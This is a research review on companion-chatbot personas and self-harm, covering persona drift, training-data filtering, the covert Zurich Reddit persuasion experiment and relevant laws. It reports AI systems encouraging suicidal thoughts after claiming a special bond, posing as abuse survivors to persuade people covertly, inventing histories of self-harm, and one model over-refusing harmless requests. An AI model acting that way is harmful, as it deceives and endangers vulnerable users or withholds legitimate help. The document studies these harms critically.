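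Developers may also take more care over self-harm when they train their models. When Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika, far fewer of its replies were harmful in the scenario about using self-harm to cope than in some of the scenarios about eating disorders. A model could therefore learn a self-harm forum's norms in pretraining and still reproduce them less often than those of a dieting community.

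The community studies show that a fairly small amount of text is enough to make a model write like a member of a harmful community, but not that ordinary chatbots learned to talk about self-harm this way.

### How conversations move a persona

A character description can lose influence as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models departed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed reason is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows. This could weaken both a safety instruction and a description that gives a character a troubled past. But a past that the character has already described to the user may persist, because it is now part of the conversation and the user may keep returning to it.

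Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the assistant role. Practical questions brought models back towards that role. So a conversation need not get steadily worse, but someone who writes mainly about her distress may seldom send messages that have this effect.

Moving away from the assistant role does not always cause harm. In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B was given 275 roles and asked harmful questions. Roles further from the assistant tended to produce more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Likewise, a friend who has recovered from self-harm and one who recommends it might be equally far from the assistant.

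In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress. It was cautious at first, but later claimed a special bond with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers then replayed the user's messages using a technique they call activation capping, which keeps the model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant role. This time the model recognized the distress and gently suggested contact with other people.

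Across 1,100 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a persona, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. In another example, Qwen still played its assigned character under the cap, but it refused unethical requests or suggested something legal. A companion service might therefore be able to keep its characters and prevent some of the harm. The researchers did not measure whether capping would stop a character from claiming to have self-harmed.

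Newer models also drift, at least in other settings. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations on transcripts of long coding sessions. Some changed substantially and others very little, and neither model family nor reasoning ability alone predicted how much a model changed. The sessions were much longer than the coding conversations in which Lu's models had stayed close to the assistant persona. The results are a reason to expect drift in long emotional conversations too, but *ContextEcho* did not test those.

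### What filtering would remove

The most direct remedy is to remove pro-self-harm text from the training data. Evidence from other subjects suggests that this works better for information than for attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, and that later training could not easily restore it. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The paper suggests this may be because a model needs precise knowledge to explain a scientific procedure but not to be rude or compliant.

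By the same reasoning, filtering might make a model worse at describing techniques of self-harm without stopping it from writing approvingly of self-harm. A model learns to express sympathy and agreement from many other texts, and it could combine them into a message that treats self-harm as a reasonable way to cope. The invented example would then be too optimistic, because a model trained without the forum member's posts would still write somewhat like the forum member.

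Filtering can also make a model worse at recognizing danger. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. Models trained on more of these posts initially wrote more toxic text, but they also had clearer internal representations of toxicity. When the researchers steered them away from toxicity, they became less toxic than models trained only on clean text. This held only up to a certain proportion of 4chan posts.

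Talk about self-harm is often less overt than the abuse on 4chan, and members of restricted communities have used altered spellings and ambiguous tags. A model that was never trained on such language may miss it when a user is in trouble. But training on it does not guarantee a good answer. In the *SAFE-Teen* tests, models sometimes identified a risk in their written reasoning and still did not ask about it.

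A developer who removed whole message boards from training data to get rid of posts about techniques would also harm people in recovery, because the supportive posts, which were far more common in Whitlock's sample, would be lost too. The model would then have fewer examples of how people congratulate someone on a month without self-harm or talk them through a bad night. This loss would mostly affect people who later ask a chatbot for help, unlike the deletion of recovery posts from platforms, which hurt the people who wrote them.

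Developers could filter page by page instead. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier that separates harmful pages from pages that only discuss a harmful topic. For self-inflicted harm, its precision and recall were both 0.88. Given 1,000 harmful pages, a filter with those scores would catch 880, miss 120 and wrongly remove about 120 other pages. It might misjudge pages such as recovery stories that describe the writer's worst years.

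### Keeping the text and adding to it

Developers can also keep harmful text and change how the model learns from it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful passages so that they explain the danger, which preserves useful information. The resulting models may have become too cautious, however. One that Minder and colleagues tested refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models.

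The method Minder's team developed keeps the original text and adds short reflections to it. Another model wrote these reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, and each was inserted at a random point in the text. They were added to every document the classifier had marked as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text. Each reflection responded in the first person to the passage before it, following a written set of values. The team then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on all the documents without reflections, one was trained without the harmful documents, and others were trained on the documents with reflections.

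The versions that saw reflections throughout pretraining followed the written values best. They also made the fewest risky choices in moral dilemmas, about 18 percentage points fewer than the version without reflections. Filtering alone brought no comparable improvement. In a smaller experiment, models that learned from the reflections but not from the documents around them lost most of the improvement in following the values.

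A reflection on a text about self-harm could accept the writer's pain, disagree that self-harm is the answer, and mention someone who could help, much as a skilled counsellor does. But a careless reflection could teach the model to treat a distressed person as a source of harmful content. The experiment did not measure replies to people who self-harm. Further training on chemistry texts also weakened the benefits until the team mixed some safety examples back in.

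Developers could also add recovery stories to the training data, which would give the model more examples of people who found other ways to cope. A peer-like character might then sound more like a friend who has recovered than like a forum member. But the character might also claim past self-harm more often, since recovery stories usually begin with such a claim. A developer who wants to prevent these claims would have to address them separately.

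### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the same persona on two models that differ only in whether their training data included pro-self-harm forum text, so nobody can say how much that text contributes to what a persona writes about self-harm.

Using Minder's experiment as a template, researchers could pretrain one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the pro-self-harm posts. For a third, they could instead remove an equal amount of text from unrelated forums, in case losing any forum posts makes a model worse at casual conversation. All three would then go through the same later training. The researchers would need to repeat the whole process several times for each version to tell a real effect from chance.

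Researchers could then give every model two character descriptions, identical except that one includes a history of self-harm, and run the same simulated conversations with each. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who try to form a personal bond with them, could supply part of the method. It combines four simulated users with five patterns of growing attachment, in conversations of up to 12 turns. Researchers would count claims of past self-harm separately from the six signs of normalization, and check how often each model recognized a crisis.

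If a model trained without pro-self-harm posts claimed a history of self-harm just as often but approved of self-harm less, the forums would be a source of the approval but not of the invented history. If the models behaved alike, other text, later training or the character description would be enough to explain both. If filtering reduced approval but made the model miss more crises, developers would have to weigh one harm against the other.

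A small experiment could be misleading because an effect of forum text might appear only in larger models. In Minder's work, the advantage in moral dilemmas was only about 2 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 18 points in the larger model, which was also trained on five times as much text. Large AI companies have the computing power to run the comparison at a more realistic size, and they know what is in their own training data.

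A cheaper study would follow Chu's approach and train copies of one finished model on posts from either a pro-self-harm forum or a recovery forum. It could show what a model can learn from each, but not whether chatbots already in use learned it from such forums. Even the full comparison could not trace a single message such as Shonie's to its source. To do that, investigators would need the model, the character's description and the complete chat.

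## What an AI persona may claim about its own past

The company that runs a character could forbid accounts of the character's own self-harm, wherever they come from. The case for a ban is stronger if an invented past changes what people believe or do.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known study of AI accounts with invented pasts was about opinions, not self-harm. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to challenge and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The researchers did not tell the forum that the comments came from AI.

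The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Each time, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the one to post.

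Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13 to 25%), generic replies 17% (12 to 23%) and replies from the specially trained model 9% (5 to 14%). Human commenters won one about 3% of the time. These figures come from 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team dropped those that people later deleted. The comparison with human commenters was not randomized, and each AI reply was picked as the best of 16 drafts, which few people do with their own comments.

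404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI accounts posed as a rape survivor and a domestic violence shelter worker, among others. The abstract does not mention these identities. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The model labeled 42.9% as claiming an identity in the first person and 64.7% as appealing to personal experience. The claimed identities included professions and nationalities as well as painful pasts. Earlier research on the forum found that most human-written counter-arguments made no claim to authority.

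The experiment did not test whether the invented pasts made the comments more persuasive. The researchers did not assign invented pasts at random, and the comments had other strengths. Nearly three quarters of them cited outside sources, for example. Comparing the deltas won with and without an invented past would not isolate its effect, because a model may invent a survivor mainly on certain topics, and people may change their minds more easily on some topics than on others. To test the effect fairly, researchers would need to decide at random whether to post the same argument with or without the invented past.

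The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators objected that the accounts had impersonated people and that nobody had consented. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study as important, saying that they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had consented.

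The university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A university spokesperson said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The persuasion rates therefore come from a short abstract rather than a full paper.

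Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to one another. Losing that trust would do even more harm on a self-harm support forum, where members already look out for "posers". If members suspected that some of the others were software, they could start to doubt people who really needed help.

### Chatbots that share feelings or a past

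*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the invented past. The researchers recruited 210 people to talk with GPT-4o about worries over work and careers, and analysed the results from 170. One group talked to an ordinary chatbot, and another to a chatbot that could briefly mention feelings or preferences of its own. For the third group, the system asked about each person's worry and invented five characters who had faced something similar, and the person chose one to talk to.

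The characters with a similar past scored highest on every measure of rapport, most clearly on whether participants found the conversation relevant and felt a bond. Brief remarks such as "I've felt that too" helped only slightly. A detailed story therefore seems to build more rapport than simply claiming to share a feeling.

However, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the character may have raised the scores by itself. No group heard the same story told about somebody else, so the benefit may have come from hearing a relevant example, regardless of who experienced it.

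Users disclosed something deeply personal in 62.0% of their replies when a character had just done the same, and in 24.9% of their replies to its other messages. Users of the ordinary chatbot, which revealed nothing about itself, did so 37.7% of the time. By these figures, a character would draw out more disclosure overall than the chatbot only if more than about a third of its messages were deeply personal. A character that made such disclosures less often might change when users opened up without making them open up more.

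Disclosing more could help someone who self-harms move towards getting help, but a badly designed persona could exploit what they disclose. Oh and colleagues describe careers as a lower-risk subject, but warn that in mental health, a persona that pretends to have shared a user's experience could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help.

People sometimes respond better to a chatbot that poses as a doctor than to one that poses as a survivor of an illness. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, showed Black women in the United States the opening messages of a scripted chatbot about breast cancer screening. The chatbot appeared as a breast cancer survivor, as a doctor, or without a persona, and the survivor and doctor each spoke either directly or politely. The women trusted the polite doctor most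 and were most willing to use it. However, they watched an animation instead of having a conversation, and they may have wanted expertise more than sympathy when booking a screening. A teenager who feels alone with self-harm might prefer a chatbot that claims to have been through the same thing.

A chatbot can also encourage attachment through its general manner. In an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), making a model seek a relationship with its users raised their sense of being understood by 10.3 percentage points. Their comfort with sharing personal information rose by only 2.5 points, perhaps because it was already high.

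Not everyone wants a chatbot with feelings. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants were more willing to confide in a chatbot that seemed capable of real feelings, while others preferred one that was obviously not human because they felt less judged. The latter preference fits the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which people often chose a chatbot to avoid burdening anyone.

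### Whether knowing it is an AI removes the effect

People on Reddit had no reason to think they were arguing with software. Participants in the careers experiment knew the characters were software, since they chose from characters the system had just generated and then filled in a questionnaire about a "virtual agent". They still felt more of a bond with a character that claimed a past similar to their own.

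The study of RecoveryTeller, the chatbot that posed as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder, is more relevant to self-harm. According to *Collective Voice*, 26 women with eating disorders used RecoveryTeller for ten days and WellnessBot, which gave similar advice without claiming a past, for another ten. Twelve started with RecoveryTeller and 14 with WellnessBot. The researchers told the women beforehand that RecoveryTeller's experience was simulated.

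| Comparison | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| More emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| More willing to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| More informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| More trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Preferred overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Knowing that the past was invented did not stop these women from bonding with the chatbot. The knowledge may have limited their trust, but the study cannot show this because it had no group that believed RecoveryTeller was a person. Researchers could measure how much an AI label reduces the effect by giving the same story to people who know it comes from an AI and to people who do not. Including the second group would raise the same ethical problem as the Zurich experiment.

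Many of the women also thought the stories were based on real people's recoveries. They were partly right, since models learn from what people write. But the researchers had no vetted collection of recovery stories to give the chatbot, so its stories did not come from any identifiable person. A notice that the speaker is an AI would not correct this misunderstanding.

One participant wrote that she often felt she wanted to die, and asked whether RecoveryTeller had ever felt that way. It claimed that it had, many times, and told her how it had coped. She responded as though she had learned something about RecoveryTeller. The researchers read the conversations every day and found no message that encouraged self-harm, but she had taken comfort in an invented experience while in such distress.

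The chatbot's invented recovery could also discourage people. One woman said that hearing from someone already recovered made her own recovery feel further away. Another trusted the chatbot less because it kept claiming to have had exactly the same experiences as her.

Some people do not believe the label. *RealityTest* (2026) draws on Reddit threads about whether a speaker is human or a machine. Several are from a forum for Character.AI users, who asked whether a person was behind the character they were talking to.

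### What the laws require

Lawmakers in California and New York have focused on whether users know they are talking to software and on how companies respond to self-harm. California's *CA SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. An operator could argue that a service everyone knows to be AI needs no notice.

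New York's rule is simpler. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

The two states also treat self-harm differently. California requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services if they bring up self-harm or suicide. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) instead requires reasonable efforts to detect and address users' own expressions of self-harm. By his mother's account, J.F. had not mentioned self-harm when the character Shonie claimed to have hurt itself, so New York's protocol would have had nothing to detect. California's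 wording could cover Shonie's message, but the duty is to maintain a protocol, so one message that got past it would not necessarily break the law.

False credentials come under a separate California law, AB 489. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that the law bars developers and companies that deploy AI from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides the output. A character could break this rule by claiming to have practised as a psychiatrist for ten years, but the rule doesn't cover a claim to have been a psychiatrist's patient.

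| Subject | California SB 243 | California AB 489 | New York companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the speaker is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | Not covered | At the start and every three hours |
| Self-harm content from the chatbot | Protocol to prevent it | Not covered | Not directly covered |
| User mentions self-harm | Referral to crisis services | Not covered | Detection and referral |
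| False credentials | Not covered | Bars posing as a licensed health professional | Not covered |
| Invented past | Possibly, if it involves self-harm | Only if it implies a licence | Not covered |

Penalties in New York can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California requires operators to publish their protocols and report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. Referral counts would not show how often characters claimed to self-harm.

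China also regulates the emotional relationship between user and chatbot. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft rules of late 2025 as an expansion from controlling online content to preventing addiction and other psychological harm. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. China Daily (2026) reports that the measures ban content that encourages self-harm or suicide, and also ban inducing emotional dependency that could distort a user's real relationships. For minors, the ban extends to content that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses.

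None of these bans specifically targets an invented past. But Shonie's message, which mixed self-harm with a fear of losing J.F.'s love, could plausibly fall under several of them. A character's calm account of having recovered from self-harm would be much harder to fit under any.

The British offence of encouraging serious self-harm would probably not cover such a character either. General consumer law might, since a false personal history could count as deceiving a customer. J.F.'s mother sued partly under Texas's law on deceptive trade practices, but the case settled before any court decided whether that law applied.

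Company rules can have the same gap as the notice laws. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies required customers to tell users when they were interacting with an automated system, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. A companion app could meet that requirement and still give its character a history of self-harm. The Zurich experiment also shows that a customer can easily mislead a model about whether users have agreed to take part. To prevent false personal histories, a company would need to check its models' replies as well as write a policy.

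### Four possible rules

A company or a legislature could ban all claims of lived experience by an AI persona. Every such claim is false, and the people most likely to be moved by one may be the least able to remember that it is false. The women who used RecoveryTeller had agreed to a study, heard an explanation and had researchers reading their chats. A 15-year-old alone with a companion app has none of these protections. Users might also lose little from a ban, since more of the women preferred WellnessBot, which gave similar advice without claiming a past.

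But a complete ban would take away something many people value. Eighteen of the 26 women felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller, and some said its story gave them hope. A ban would also rule out ordinary fiction, such as a detective with a dead partner or a soldier with bad dreams. It would be awkward to enforce, because models sometimes use phrases such as "our ancestors" even when nobody has designed a human past for them. It also would not stop a character that claims no past from encouraging self-harm, as apparently happened in the Kentucky case.

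A narrower ban could cover only minors, or only claims about self-harm. Either version would still allow most fiction while restricting the cases where a mistake could do the most damage. A ban on claims of past self-harm would also be fairly easy to test, since a company could ask each of its characters about self-harm and read the answers.

It is hard to decide whom and what a rule should cover. A rule for minors works only if companies can tell who is a minor, and it would leave out adults who self-harm. A rule only about self-harm would allow a character to claim an eating disorder or a suicide attempt, unless lawmakers added those. It might also stop a character from describing a recovery, though users could still hear recovery stories from real people.

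Lawmakers could instead require disclosure but allow fiction, which is closest to the approach in California and New York. Adults often enjoy stories they know are invented, and the RecoveryTeller study suggests that some can benefit from such stories even when ill. A government that banned them would be deciding for those adults that the comfort was not worth having.

But the same study is the best evidence against relying on disclosure, because the women had been warned and many still treated the stories as real experience. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise argue that disclosure rules are not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves credible. It might help to tell users that a character's past is made up when the character describes it. Such a notice would address the misunderstanding more directly than a reminder every three hours that the speaker is not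 human, but it would also spoil the story, so companies would have a reason to make it easy to miss.

The chatbot's remaining option is to pass on real people's experience and say whose it is, with a phrase such as "people who have been through this say". Such a statement can be true, and it can offer proof that people recover, which an invented character cannot. Some of RecoveryTeller's users wanted this, including one who suggested that the chatbot could tell her what other people do in her situation. *Collective Voice* recommends presenting such chatbots as go-betweens that pass on the experience of people who have recovered.

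Attributing an experience to "people" is honest only if real accounts support it. A model can invent these people as easily as it invents a past, and the claim may be more convincing because it seems to come from many of them. A service would need a collection of real accounts, the narrators' permission, and a way to check that the chatbot repeats them accurately. It would also have to choose carefully which accounts to use, because telling a teenager that many people cope by hurting themselves could make self-harm look common, even if every account was true. An account of how someone stopped would give her something else to try.
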